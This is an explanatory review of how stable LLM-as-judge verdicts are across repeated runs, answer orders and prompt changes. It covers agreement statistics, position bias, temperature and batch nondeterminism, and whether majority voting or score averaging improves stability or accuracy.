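# Self-reflection, repeated sampling and debate as ways to make LLM judges more stable

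## What it means for an LLM judge to be stable

An LLM judge is a large language model that evaluates text, usually text written by another language model. A developer gives the judge the material and some instructions in a prompt, and it returns a verdict. The same judge can return different verdicts on the same material, so researchers have tried taking a vote across several sampled verdicts, asking the judge to revise its first answer, and having several judges debate. An experiment can show whether these methods make verdicts steadier without showing whether they make them more accurate.

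### What judges do and where their verdicts go

Most judging tasks involve checking a rule, scoring one output or comparing two. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) uses a benchmark of each kind. In SummaC, the judge labels a summary of a news article as consistent or inconsistent with the article. In SummEval, it rates a summary from 1 to 5 on coherence, factual consistency, fluency and relevance. In MT-Bench, it reads two models' replies to the same user and picks the better one or declares a tie. Evaluating a single output is called pointwise judging, and comparing two is called pairwise judging.

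The prompts can be very plain. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) uses a pointwise prompt that lists helpfulness, accuracy, clarity and completeness as things to consider, then requires one integer from 0 to 100 and no explanation. A single-pass verdict is the result of one such call, without the judge reviewing its answer or another judge being used.

When LLM judges rank models on a benchmark, averaging may cancel out occasional stray verdicts. Individual verdicts matter more in other uses. *Bias in the Loop* (2026) notes that developers use LLM judges for code when running tests or paying for human review is impractical. *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026) concerns a judge that checks yes-or-no criteria and gates each step of a running system, so a single verdict decides what happens next.

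Judges also supply training signals. Reinforcement learning adjusts a model towards outputs that earn a higher reward, and for open-ended writing no automatic check exists to provide one, so developers use a judge's score. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models that score as a sum:

$$J = r_{\text{true}} + B + \epsilon$$

Here $r_{\text{true}}$ is the reward the output deserves, $B$ is the judge's bias, such as favoring long answers, and $\epsilon$ is noise. The model being trained receives only the total.

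Even a little noise in a judge's verdicts can matter in training, because GRPO, a common training algorithm, samples a group of responses to each query and rewards each one relative to the rest. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) gives an example with eight responses, where six score 0.8, one scores 0.6 and one scores 0, so 15 of the 28 possible pairs are ties. If one random verdict raises or lowers the score of one of the six tied responses, the model learns from a difference that does not exist. The choice of judge matters too. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained the same small model on medical and scientific questions with five different judges, and the resulting scores varied substantially depending on the judge alone.

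### Four kinds of stability

A judge is stable to the extent that its verdict stays the same when something that should not matter changes. It may be stable under one such change but not another.

An LLM judge is stable if its verdict stays the same when something irrelevant changes. The simplest such change is a new run of the identical prompt. Another is the order of the answers in a pairwise comparison. A third kind covers other irrelevant changes to the prompt, such as rewording an instruction or padding an answer without improving it. Repeating a prompt doesn't show whether answer order or these other changes affect the verdict. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) points out that agreement across repeated samples at one prompt measures only the noise of text generation, and that testing whether verdicts depend on phrasing requires varying the phrasing.

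The fourth kind of stability is how consistently a judge keeps its verdict in a discussion, where it gives a verdict, reads an objection and gives a verdict again. One can count how often the verdict changes between rounds. But unlike a change between two identical runs, a change between rounds may be a correction prompted by a good argument in the objection.

### Where the variation comes from

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, describe the steps. The model computes a raw score $z_i$ for every token in its vocabulary, converts the scores into probabilities, and a decoder then draws the next token at random from those probabilities. A setting called temperature, $T$, controls how spread out they are:

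$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

At a low temperature, nearly all the probability falls on the top-scoring token, and at temperature 0, by convention, the decoder always picks it. Each token becomes part of the input for the next, so one different word early in a judge's reasoning can lead to a different verdict.

The obvious way to make a judge more stable is to lower its temperature, and *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) ran its judge at 0.1 for this reason. Some models don't allow this. In its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, Anthropic tells developers to leave temperature out of their requests, so a team using these models as judges cannot turn sampling off. An error message in *GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, likewise shows that the interface accepts only the default temperature of 1.

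Setting the temperature to 0 does not guarantee identical output either. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces the remaining variation to rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of additions affects the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the order of additions depends on the batch's size, which depends on how busy the server is. Other users' requests can therefore slightly change the scores that determine a judge's verdict.

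Thinking Machines sent one prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different responses. All 1,000 matched for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". After the engineers rewrote the arithmetic routines so that batch size no longer affected the order of additions, all 1,000 responses were identical. Thinking Machines counted differences in wording, but a judge could word its reasons in 80 ways and still reach the same verdict. Small differences in the arithmetic are presumably most likely to change a verdict when the call is close.

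Even a perfectly deterministic judge can be affected by the order of the answers, because swapping them changes its input. *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models* (2024) attributes this effect to two components of the transformer, the architecture behind these models. These are the position encoding, which marks where each token stands, and the causal mask, which lets each token draw only on the tokens before it. The mask means that the model can use the first answer when processing the second, but not the reverse. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (2026) derives from the architecture a built-in bias towards certain positions, often a U-shaped one that favours the beginning and end of the text. Running the same prompt again with the answers in the same order does not remove that bias.

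### How to measure it

The plainest measure is raw agreement, the share of $N$ items on which two sets of verdicts match:

$$p_o = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{I}\left(y_i^{(1)} = y_i^{(2)}\right)$$

The indicator $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 when the two verdicts on item $i$ are equal and 0 otherwise. When both sets of verdicts come from the same judge with the same prompt, the result is repeat-run agreement.

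Raw agreement flatters a judge that nearly always gives the same verdict, because two such runs would often match by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each verdict appears in each run. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

Suppose a judge checks a batch of answers twice, says "pass" 80% of the time in each run, and agrees with itself on 85% of items. Two unrelated runs with those habits would both say "pass" on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of items and both say "fail" on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so chance agreement is 0.68. Kappa is then (0.85 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.53, which is a good deal less impressive than 85%. The full breakdown shows where the weakness lies:

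| | Second run: pass | Second run: fail |
|---|---|---|
| First run: pass | 72.5% | 7.5% |
| First run: fail | 7.5% | 12.5% |

The judge failed 20% of items the first time, but passed more than a third of those the second time. If it were used as a gate, people could get many rejected answers through by resubmitting them.

Correcting for chance can even reverse the conclusion. Haldar and Hockenmaier describe two raters who both use the same label 95% of the time. Chance alone would make them agree on 90.5% of items, so an observed agreement of 90% is worse than chance. But kappa also depends on how often each verdict is given. If the judge in the earlier example had passed half the items instead of 80%, the same 85% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.70. Kappas from test sets with different mixes of good and bad answers are therefore hard to compare, and it helps to see the raw agreement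 and the share of each verdict beside them.

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the observed disagreement among the verdicts on each item divided by the disagreement expected if verdicts fell on items at random. It works with more than two runs and with missing verdicts. When the verdicts are scores, it can also count a 2 against a 3 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5. Haldar and Hockenmaier ran each judge three times, computed alpha over the three runs, and took 0.8 as the commonly accepted threshold for good agreement.

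For pairwise judging the basic measure is the position flip rate, the share of comparisons whose winner changes when the two answers swap places:

$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{I}\left(w_i^{AB} \neq w_i^{BA}\right)$$

Here $w_i$ is the winning answer, whichever slot it occupied. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, also measure position bias, which is how far the first slot's share of wins over both orders is from 50%. A judge that picks the first slot in both orders on 10% of items, and the second slot in both orders on another 10%, has a flip rate of 20% but a position bias of zero. The flip rate also includes ordinary randomness. If a judge changes its verdict on 10% of items when the order stays the same, a flip rate of 10% is no evidence of an order effect.

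The consistency rate extends the idea to any irrelevant change. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Many Minds*, define it as

$$CR = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{I}\left(y^i = y^i_{\text{modified}}\right)$$

where $y^i$ is the verdict on the original prompt and $y^i_{\text{modified}}$ the verdict on the altered one. They altered the prompt in four ways: they swapped the answers, lengthened one of them, added a claim that most people prefer one of them, or told the judge to work through the task itself before judging. For swapped answers the consistency rate is simply 1 minus the flip rate. The last alteration is an odd member of the set, since working through the task first might well improve a verdict, and a low consistency rate there need not be a fault.

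### Stable and wrong

Validity is separate from stability and means that the verdict is right, as measured against human labels or a known answer. If a judge always picks the first answer, and the better answer comes first in 50 of 100 comparisons, its repeat-run agreement is 100% but its accuracy is 50%, the same as chance. Its kappa against the correct labels is 0. Norman and colleagues use this imaginary judge to explain a milder pattern they found in real models, which were almost perfectly repeatable but strongly favored one position.

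Swapping the answers would expose that judge, with a flip rate of 100%, but no stability test exposes a judge that gives every answer 7 out of 10. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose measuring both how often a verdict stays the same under an edit that should not affect it and how often it changes under an edit that should. The constant judge scores 1 on the first measure and 0 on the second, and they prove that neither score limits the other. They tested seven judges on whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence, with human annotators deciding which edits changed the right answer. At one setting, verdicts stayed the same under 94.5% of the harmless edits but changed under only 31.9% of the edits that mattered. By the same reasoning, a technique that raises agreement, such as voting, has no predictable effect on whether a judge responds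 to changes that matter.

Instability limits how accurate a judge can be. When two runs give opposite verdicts on a yes-or-no question with one right answer, one of them is wrong. If a judge's verdicts differ between two runs on 15% of such questions, its average error rate across those runs must be at least 7.5%. Making the judge stable removes this limit but doesn't guarantee accuracy.

A judge's verdicts alone cannot establish its validity. Zhu had Claude Haiku 4.5 mark short science answers against ten-point checklists and computed the kind of internal-consistency coefficient that psychologists use for exams. It was 0.5223 for the judge's marks and 0.5231 for the correct marks, so it reflected the answers being marked and gave almost no information about the judge. Only comparison with the correct marks revealed that the judge credited 10.4% of the points that were missing and rejected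 0.1% of those that were present. Because these errors are mostly in one direction, they will not cancel over repeated runs as symmetric noise would.

### Three ways of asking again

Self-consistency voting samples several reasoned answers to the same prompt from one model. The most common verdict among them becomes the result.

In self-revision, the judge criticises its own earlier verdict and tries to improve it. Some versions add external feedback, such as a test result or a retrieved source, to help the judge check whether the verdict is right.

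In a debate among judges, several model instances give verdicts, read each other's reasons and answer again, for one or more rounds. In a related design, another model, called a meta-judge, receives the judges' verdicts and either selects one or writes its own.

"Self-consistency" has two meanings in this literature. Chen and colleagues use it for the voting method, while Norman and colleagues use it for a measurement of how often a judge's individual runs match its own majority verdict. A judge with high self-consistency in the second sense may never have been used with voting, and the always-first judge would score perfectly. Calling the method "self-consistency voting" and the measurement "repeat-run agreement" avoids confusion.

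## How stable single-pass verdicts are

Voting, self-revision and debate can make a judge more stable only if its single-pass verdicts vary. Researchers who ran the same judge repeatedly on the same items have found anything from almost no variation to changed verdicts on more than a third of the items. Two of the main studies had very different results even though both used MT-Bench.

### Repeated runs with sampling on

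Haldar and Hockenmaier tested three judges whose weights anyone can download: Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, Qwen 3 with 32 billion, and a Qwen model trained on the outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. They set the temperature to 0.6. Krippendorff's alpha over each judge's three runs came out as follows:

| Judge | SummaC (consistent or inconsistent) | MT-Bench (A, B or tie) |
|---|---|---|
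| Llama 3.1 | 0.326 | 0.265 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.628 | 0.507 |
| Qwen 3 | 0.788 | 0.563 |

No judge reached the usual alpha threshold of 0.8 on either benchmark. Qwen 3 was the most consistent of the three, but it gave the same verdict in all three runs on only 61.3% of MT-Bench comparisons. Its agreement with itself was only slightly higher than the agreement between different human raters on the same comparisons, which had an alpha of 0.478.

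On SummEval, stability depended on the criterion. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 3 gave fairly stable scores for coherence and factual consistency, but all three judges had low alphas for fluency. Alpha's correction for chance may partly explain the low fluency values, since it can lower alpha sharply if a judge gives nearly every summary the same score.

Haldar and Hockenmaier also tried up to ten runs and found no significant effect on alpha. This is expected, because alpha depends on the average disagreement between pairs of runs, and extra runs only make the estimate of that average more precise. The result isn't evidence against voting, which combines the runs into one verdict. Changing the prompt didn't help much either. Qwen 3's alpha on SummaC stayed at about 0.78 when the prompt included ten worked examples or told the judge to think step by step.

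### Repeated runs at temperature 0

Norman and colleagues ran a much larger study, collecting about 541,000 judgments from 21 models in March and April 2026. To measure stability, they had 17 of these models judge each pair of answers three to five times in both orders, at temperature 0. The pairs came from MT-Bench and JudgeBench, a set of 350 harder comparisons in which one answer is objectively correct. The table shows six of the judges, with their alpha over repeated runs, position flip rate, and accuracy on JudgeBench.

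| Judge | MT-Bench alpha | MT-Bench flip rate | JudgeBench alpha | JudgeBench flip rate | JudgeBench accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.977 | 0.035 | 0.978 | 0.020 | 96.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.958 | 0.038 | 0.974 | 0.022 | 95.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.932 | 0.114 | 0.933 | 0.105 | 81.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.954 | 0.077 | 0.892 | 0.253 | 66.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.959 | 0.127 | 0.896 | 0.380 | 67.6% |
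| Qwen 3 8B | 0.992 | 0.189 | 0.979 | 0.367 | 64.5% |
| Mean of all 17 | 0.944 | 0.099 | 0.913 | 0.173 | 80.7% |

Even the lowest alpha on MT-Bench, 0.888, was far above any in the earlier study. The judges differ much more in their flip rates. From MT-Bench to the harder JudgeBench, GPT-4o-mini's flip rate tripled, while those of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 fell by over 40%. Position probably affects strong judges less on JudgeBench because they can work out which answer is correct, which weak judges often can't. On MT-Bench, quality is partly a matter of taste, so even strong judges face close calls.

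### Why a repeatable judge can still flip

The most repeatable judge in the table on both benchmarks, Qwen 3 8B, also has one of the highest flip rates. A simplified model of a pairwise verdict shows how the two go together. Suppose the judge only has to write "first" or "second", and let $d$ be the raw score of "first" minus that of "second". The temperature formula then reduces to

$$P(\text{first}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d/T}}$$

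Let $q$ be how much more the content of answer A appeals to the judge than that of answer B, and let $b$ be a bonus for whichever answer comes first. When A comes first, $d = b + q$. When B comes first, $d = b - q$. If $b > |q|$, then $d$ is positive in both orders, and at temperature 0 the judge always picks the first answer. Repeated runs in the same order therefore agree, but swapping the order changes the winner.

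With $b = 2$, $q = 0.5$ and a temperature of 1, the judge would pick the first slot 92% of the time when A is there and 82% of the time when B is there. At a temperature of 0, it would pick the first slot every time, whichever answer is there, so its verdicts would be perfectly repeatable but the underlying bias would be unchanged.

The published figures allow a rough estimate of how much of a flip rate is noise. If each side wins about half the time, chance disagreement is 50%, so GPT-4o-mini's alpha of 0.896 on JudgeBench means that two identical runs disagree on about 0.5 × (1 − 0.896) = 5% of items. Swapping the order of the answers changed the winner on 38%, so most of those flips must come from the order. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the same calculation gives about 1% disagreement between runs against a flip rate of 2%, so perhaps half of its flips are noise.

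### Why the two studies disagree

The alphas on MT-Bench ran from 0.265 to 0.563 in one study and from 0.888 to 0.992 in the other. Both studies asked for A, B or a tie, so the verdict format can't explain much of this difference. Their samples differed, though. Haldar and Hockenmaier kept only the 761 comparisons that at least two people had rated, while Norman and colleagues used 2,391. Haldar and Hockenmaier also counted a change from A to B as worse than a change from A to a tie, which affects alpha. But Qwen 3's 61.3% is a plain count, so the choice of statistic can't explain why it falls so far short of near-perfect agreement.

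The spread among three judges at one temperature shows that differences between models matter. They probably don't account for the whole gap between the two studies, because even closely related models scored very differently. Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.954 in one study, while Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.265 in the other. Qwen 3 8B scored 0.992, while the 32-billion-parameter version scored 0.563. Ability is unlikely to explain why the smaller model was so much steadier.

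The remaining differences between the studies are temperature and how much text the judge writes before its verdict. Norman and colleagues used temperature 0 and turned off or restricted built-in reasoning in models that have it. Haldar and Hockenmaier sampled at 0.6, used two reasoning models, and asked for an explanation before the MT-Bench verdict. Long reasoning at a moderate temperature gives two runs many chances to diverge. Neither study varied these factors one at a time on MT-Bench, so how much each contributes is unknown.

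A smaller experiment, Yagubyan's *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), did isolate temperature. It gave two older OpenAI models 29 pairs of deliberately close answers, 50 times each at temperature 1 and 10 times each at temperature 0. At temperature 0, the share of verdicts that went against the judge's own majority fell from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, and from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Yagubyan attributes the remaining disagreement to the servers' arithmetic, but some of it may be position bias, because the experiment shuffled the order of the answers between trials. Temperature had a similar effect on essay scoring in *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), where the chosen sampling temperature accounted for 38% to 100% of the variance between repeated scores.

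Some tasks give stable verdicts even with sampling. In *ListQA* (2026), a benchmark of factual questions whose answers are lists, GPT-OSS-120B scored 9,045 answers from each of three models five times at temperature 0.7. Between 86% and 90% of the answers received the same score in all five runs, and each model's average score barely changed. Checking listed facts leaves less room for variation than choosing the better of two good essays. Stability also varied among Yagubyan's pairs. At temperature 1, GPT-4o-mini gave the same verdict every time on 8 of the 29 pairs, but on 8 others, more than a fifth of its verdicts went against the majority.

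Temperature 0 does not make every judge stable either. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) tested four Gemini and Claude judges at that setting and found that variation in their verdicts ranged from 0.13% for a Claude Haiku model to 5–10% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Variation reached about 40% on close calls, and a consistent preference for one position did not explain it. *Jagged Judges* (2026) reports that leading models changed 2% to 9% of their verdicts when the researchers repeated the prompt at temperature 0 or added a random string to it. These figures are somewhat less reassuring than an average alpha of 0.944, and they suggest that a team should measure its own judge on the service it uses.

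Figures obtained at temperature 0 may also overstate the stability of judges that don't offer that setting. Where it is available, using it may slightly lower accuracy. Haldar and Hockenmaier found small drops on SummaC for all three judges when they turned sampling off, including 0.7 percentage points for Llama 3.1 and 0.2 for Qwen 3.

### How the form of the verdict affects stability

Developers can also change what they ask the judge to write. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* examined this with two judges, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and GPT-OSS-20B, which checked medical and scientific answers against lists of criteria. The answers in each field came from two models, which made eight settings. The researchers called the judge five times on each answer and criterion, then averaged the agreement over the ten pairs of calls.

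Judges that gave only a verdict were the most repeatable, which fits the idea that written reasoning lets runs diverge. Checking all the criteria in one call can save money, but it made verdicts less repeatable in seven of the eight settings. It also lowered accuracy in seven, measured against the majority verdict of three stronger models.

Scores from 0 to 10 were more repeatable than true-or-false verdicts, again in seven of eight settings, but the measure favours them. It computes agreement between two calls as

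$$1 - |v_a - v_b|$$

where $v$ is the score divided by 10, or 1 for "true" and 0 for "false". A judge that gives 4 on one call and 6 on the next earns an agreement of 0.8. If a system treats scores of 5 or more as a pass, those same two calls produce opposite decisions. Finer scores may well be useful as a training signal, but this result doesn't show that they would make a pass-or-fail gate steadier. With GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, they also lowered accuracy in all four settings.

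The researchers then gave the judge stricter and looser instructions about what counts as evidence and recorded how much its verdict changed. Asking for the verdict first and a critique afterwards made verdicts most robust to these changes in seven of eight settings, even though verdicts without any critique were more repeatable on identical prompts. This test of stability is slightly unfair, because a stricter standard of evidence can properly change a borderline verdict.

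### Steady scores far from human ratings

A small judge can be highly repeatable and still agree only weakly with people. Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, had LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each score 300 answers from 0 to 100, three times per answer. LLaMA gave the same score in all three runs on 97.3% of answers, and Qwen did so on 92.3%. Nine people scored the same answers, and the correlation between the average human score and the judge's average score was only 0.275 for LLaMA and 0.340 for Qwen.

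Disagreement among the human raters can't explain this, because the average correlation between any two of them was 0.967. The judges were too generous, with LLaMA scoring on average 23 points higher than the humans and Qwen nearly 10. These figures already use the mean of three runs, and since almost every run gave the same score, averaging a hundred would have left the gap about the same.

Tiwari's result comes from two small judges evaluating only answers from GPT-2, a very weak model by current standards. It does not show that strong judges are equally far from human opinion. Still, LLaMA was the more repeatable but less accurate of the two judges.

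### What averaging could remove

*Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) describes two judges that each select candidate A half the time. One chooses at random on every call, while the other bases its choice on a feature of the prompt, such as the order of the answers.

For a single pair of answers, let $p_c$ be the probability that the judge picks A under prompt version $c$, and $\bar{p}$ the average over all versions. The total variance of the verdict then splits into two parts:

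$$\bar{p}(1-\bar{p}) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_c[p_c(1-p_c)]}_{\text{random}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_c(p_c)}_{\text{systematic}}$$

Both judges have a total variance of 0.25, but it is all random for the first and all systematic for the second, whose $p_c$ is 1 in one order and 0 in the other. Taking more samples from one prompt averages out only the random part. Averaging out an order effect requires samples from both orders. Even then, a judge that always picks the first slot splits its verdicts evenly, which gives no information about which answer is better.

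The choice of judge is another systematic source of variation. In *MÖVE*, a benchmark for the German public sector, Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-4o mini ten times at temperature 0 with a fixed random seed, and its scores still varied. When they added two judges from other companies, the spread between judges was two to four times the spread between runs of one judge. On faithfulness to a source text, GPT-4o mini gave the lowest score on 90% of the samples because it required explicit support where Llama 3.3 accepted a reasonable inference, a difference in strictness that more runs would not remove.

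Over a whole test set, voting can't remove more error than the rate at which two runs disagree, which puts a rough ceiling on how much it can improve accuracy. Suppose a judge is wrong on a yes-or-no item with probability $e$ in each run. A vote over many runs corrects the item only if $e$ is below one half, and it then removes an average error of $e$. Two runs disagree on that item with probability $2e(1-e)$, which is at least $e$ whenever $e$ is below one half.

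On JudgeBench at temperature 0, that rate was about 5% for GPT-4o-mini, which got 32.4% of the comparisons wrong, and about 1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which got 3.6% wrong. By this estimate, voting over identical prompts could correct at most a sixth of GPT-4o-mini's errors and less than a third of Gemini's. Sampling at a higher temperature would make the runs differ more, so a vote would have more errors to correct, but the individual verdicts might also be worse.

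## Sampling the judge several times and taking the majority

Self-consistency voting began as a way to answer questions, mostly maths and commonsense problems. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, prompted a model to reason step by step and sampled many responses at a temperature above 0. They then ignored the reasoning and kept the most common final answer:

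$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{I}(a_i = a)$$

Here $a_i$ is the final answer in sample $i$, and $m$ is the number of samples. With 40 samples, Google's PaLM model solved 74.4% of the school maths problems in the GSM8K benchmark, up from 56.5% when it always took the most likely token.

Majority voting was based on the idea that different correct lines of reasoning end at the same answer, while mistakes tend to end at different ones. If a model gets a sum right in 40% of samples, and its mistakes are spread over six other numbers at 10% each, the right number easily wins. A judge choosing between two answers doesn't have this advantage, because all its wrong samples give the same verdict. If it is right in only 40% of samples, the wrong verdict will usually win.

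### How voting works for judges

The developer takes the majority for verdicts such as "pass" or "A is better", and the mean or median for scores. A single stray score has little effect on the median. For example, the scores 7, 7, 8, 7 and 1 have a median of 7 but a mean of 6.

In a pairwise comparison, half of the samples should show the answers in each order, because samples in the same order share the same position bias. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*, tested this on 80 pairs of answers that three of the researchers had compared by hand. GPT-4 matched the human majority on 60.9% of pairs with six samples in one order and on 62.5% with three in each order. ChatGPT went from 55.6% to 58.7%. These gains amount to one to three pairs out of 80, so they are weak evidence, though they go in the expected direction. *Inference-Time Scaling for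 Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025) describes a similar precaution for DeepSeek-GRM, a model trained to judge, whose developers shuffled the answers before each of up to 32 samples and added up the scores.

Voting is largely pointless when the judge writes only its verdict, because as the number of samples grows, the majority becomes the verdict with the highest probability, which a single call at temperature 0 also picks. Voting can help more if the judge reasons first, since the reasoning may differ between samples. It also helps when developers can't lower the model's temperature.

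### Voting can make verdicts steadier and less accurate

Suppose a judge picks answer A over answer B with probability $p = 0.7$ on each run. For an odd number of votes $k$, the probability that the majority picks A is

$$M_k = \sum_{j=(k+1)/2}^{k} \binom{k}{j} p^j (1-p)^{k-j}$$

and two separate majorities agree with probability $M_k^2 + (1-M_k)^2$. The table shows what happens to agreement and accuracy as the number of votes grows.

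| Votes | Two majorities agree | Accuracy if A is right | Accuracy if B is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 70% | 30% |
| 5 | 73% | 84% | 16% |
| 9 | 82% | 90% | 10% |

Majority voting raises agreement by the same amount whichever answer is right. If a judge picks answer A 70% of the time but B is right, taking the majority of nine votes raises its error rate from 70% to 90%.

A real test set contains some items where the judge leans towards the right answer and others where it leans towards the wrong one. If the two kinds are equally common and the lean is always 70%, the judge's accuracy is 50% with one vote, five or nine. Its agreement with itself still rises from 58% with one vote to 82% with nine, so a developer who measured only agreement would see a large improvement.

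### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet showed in 1785 that if jurors decide independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the chance that the majority is right approaches certainty as the jury grows. If each juror is more likely to be wrong, that chance approaches zero.

Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, point out that the theorem's binomial model is exact for repeated samples from one model, as long as the prompt and settings stay fixed. Each sample is then a fresh draw from the same distribution. But the probability in the theorem is the judge's chance of being right on a single item. A judge with an average accuracy of 70% may have a chance of 0.95 on some items and 0.1 on others, and voting makes the judge less accurate on the second group.

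Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, show that the theorem predicts results badly when one plugs in a judge's average accuracy. They sampled judges at temperature 0.7 on LLMBar, a benchmark of 419 deliberately tricky comparisons. The smallest judge, a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters, was right 46.3% of the time with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. Condorcet's formula with $p = 0.463$ predicts that accuracy falls to 43.1% with five votes, but the judge got about eight more items right with five votes than with one, which is only a small rise.

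Their own model gives each item a separate chance $q$ of a right verdict and assumes that these chances follow a beta distribution:

$$q \sim \text{Beta}\big(ps,\ (1-p)s\big), \qquad s = \frac{1}{\rho} - 1$$

Here $p$ is the average accuracy and $\rho$ is the correlation between the errors of different runs. When $\rho$ is near 0, the judge has about the same chance of being right on every item, so Condorcet's formula works with $p$ as that chance. When $\rho$ is near 1, the judge is almost always right on some items and almost always wrong on the rest, so voting changes very little. Even if the runs on each item are independent, as Sasahara and colleagues assume, their errors can be highly correlated across the whole test set because some items are hard for the judge every time.

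On LLMBar, $\rho$ was 0.944 to 0.972 for the Qwen3 judges and 0.664 to 0.706 for judges from the Chinese company MiniMax. In this model, two runs disagree on a share $2p(1-p)(1-\rho)$ of items. With an accuracy of 46.3% and a correlation of 0.95, that is about 2.5%, so voting can change few verdicts. The model's predictions of jury accuracy had a median error of 0.8 percentage points on LLMBar, compared with 7.8 for the formula that assumes independence. Mixing in other judges helps less than their number suggests. The ten judges in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) were equivalent to only about 3.5 independent ones.

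### What a split vote means

A vote also produces a count, and it is tempting to read a narrow result as a sign that something went wrong. If each vote is right with probability $p$, and $q = 1 - p$, a majority that wins by a margin of $d$ votes is right with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + (q/p)^d}$$

At $p = 0.7$, a majority of 14 votes is right 93.8% of the time overall, but only 84.5% of the time after an 8–6 split. A narrow majority therefore deserves somewhat less trust, though it is still probably right.

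Splits are also common when voting works well. Sasahara and colleagues define visible dissent as at least two votes on each side and show that, with $K$ votes, its probability is

$$P_{\text{vis}} = 1 - q^{K-1}(Kp + q) - p^{K-1}(Kq + p)$$

If 20 independent votes are each right 90% of the time, the majority is right more than 99.999% of the time, even though at least two of the votes disagree with it 61% of the time.

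As the number of votes $K$ grows, a correct majority and a visible split both become nearly certain. For large $K$, the chance of a wrong majority shrinks roughly like $(2\sqrt{pq})^K$, and the chance of a near-unanimous vote shrinks roughly like $p^K$. These rates are equal when $4pq = p^2$, or $p = 0.8$. At or above that accuracy, a correct majority is always more likely than a split. Below it, a split eventually becomes at least as likely, starting at 6 votes for an accuracy of 0.6, 14 for 0.7 and 32 for 0.75.

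This result describes how a vote looks to its user, and the larger panel is still more accurate. The formula for visible dissent is also symmetric in $p$ and $q$, so the votes of a judge that is right 30% of the time on an item split exactly as often as those of a judge that is right 70% of the time. The vote count can identify a close call for the judge, which may be worth sending to a person, but it can't show that the judge leans towards the wrong answer.

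### Averaging scores

The same limit applies to scores. Let $t$ be the right score for an answer, $b$ the gap between $t$ and the judge's long-run average for that answer, and $\sigma^2$ the variance between runs. The expected squared error of the mean of $k$ independent runs is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(\bar{x}_k - t)^2\right] = b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{k}$$

Averaging shrinks only the second term.

*LLM Judges as Raters*, an audit from August 2026, measured how large these parts are in essay scoring. Its author fixed the hypotheses and analysis before collecting the data. Twelve judges from four providers scored 977 practice essays for Brazil's national secondary-school exam, three times each, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The variance in the scores had these sources:

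| Source | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Differences between essays | 56.7% |
| Judge's overall severity | 16.7% |
| Judge's response to particular essays | 14.3% |
| Repeated runs | 7.8% |
| Essay topic | 3.5% |
| Judge's response to particular topics | 1.0% |

More runs reduce only the 7.8% of the variance that comes from the run. The three parts that come from the judge add up to 32% and stay the same however many times it scores the essay. For a judge picked at random from the twelve, the judge and the run together add a standard deviation of about 98 points to an essay's score, and unlimited runs would reduce this only to about 88.

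Nine of the twelve judges reached the audit's threshold for reproducible scores with a single run, and the other three needed two. Much of the variance between runs came from the sampling temperature, so averaging partly removed noise that this setting had introduced. Temperature hardly affected how severely the judges scored. Average scores at temperature 0 and 0.7 differed by at most 9 points, while Llama 3.3 70B scored 30 points above the human reference on average and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 189 below it. The audit concludes that repeating runs makes a judge's score more precise but doesn't remove its bias.

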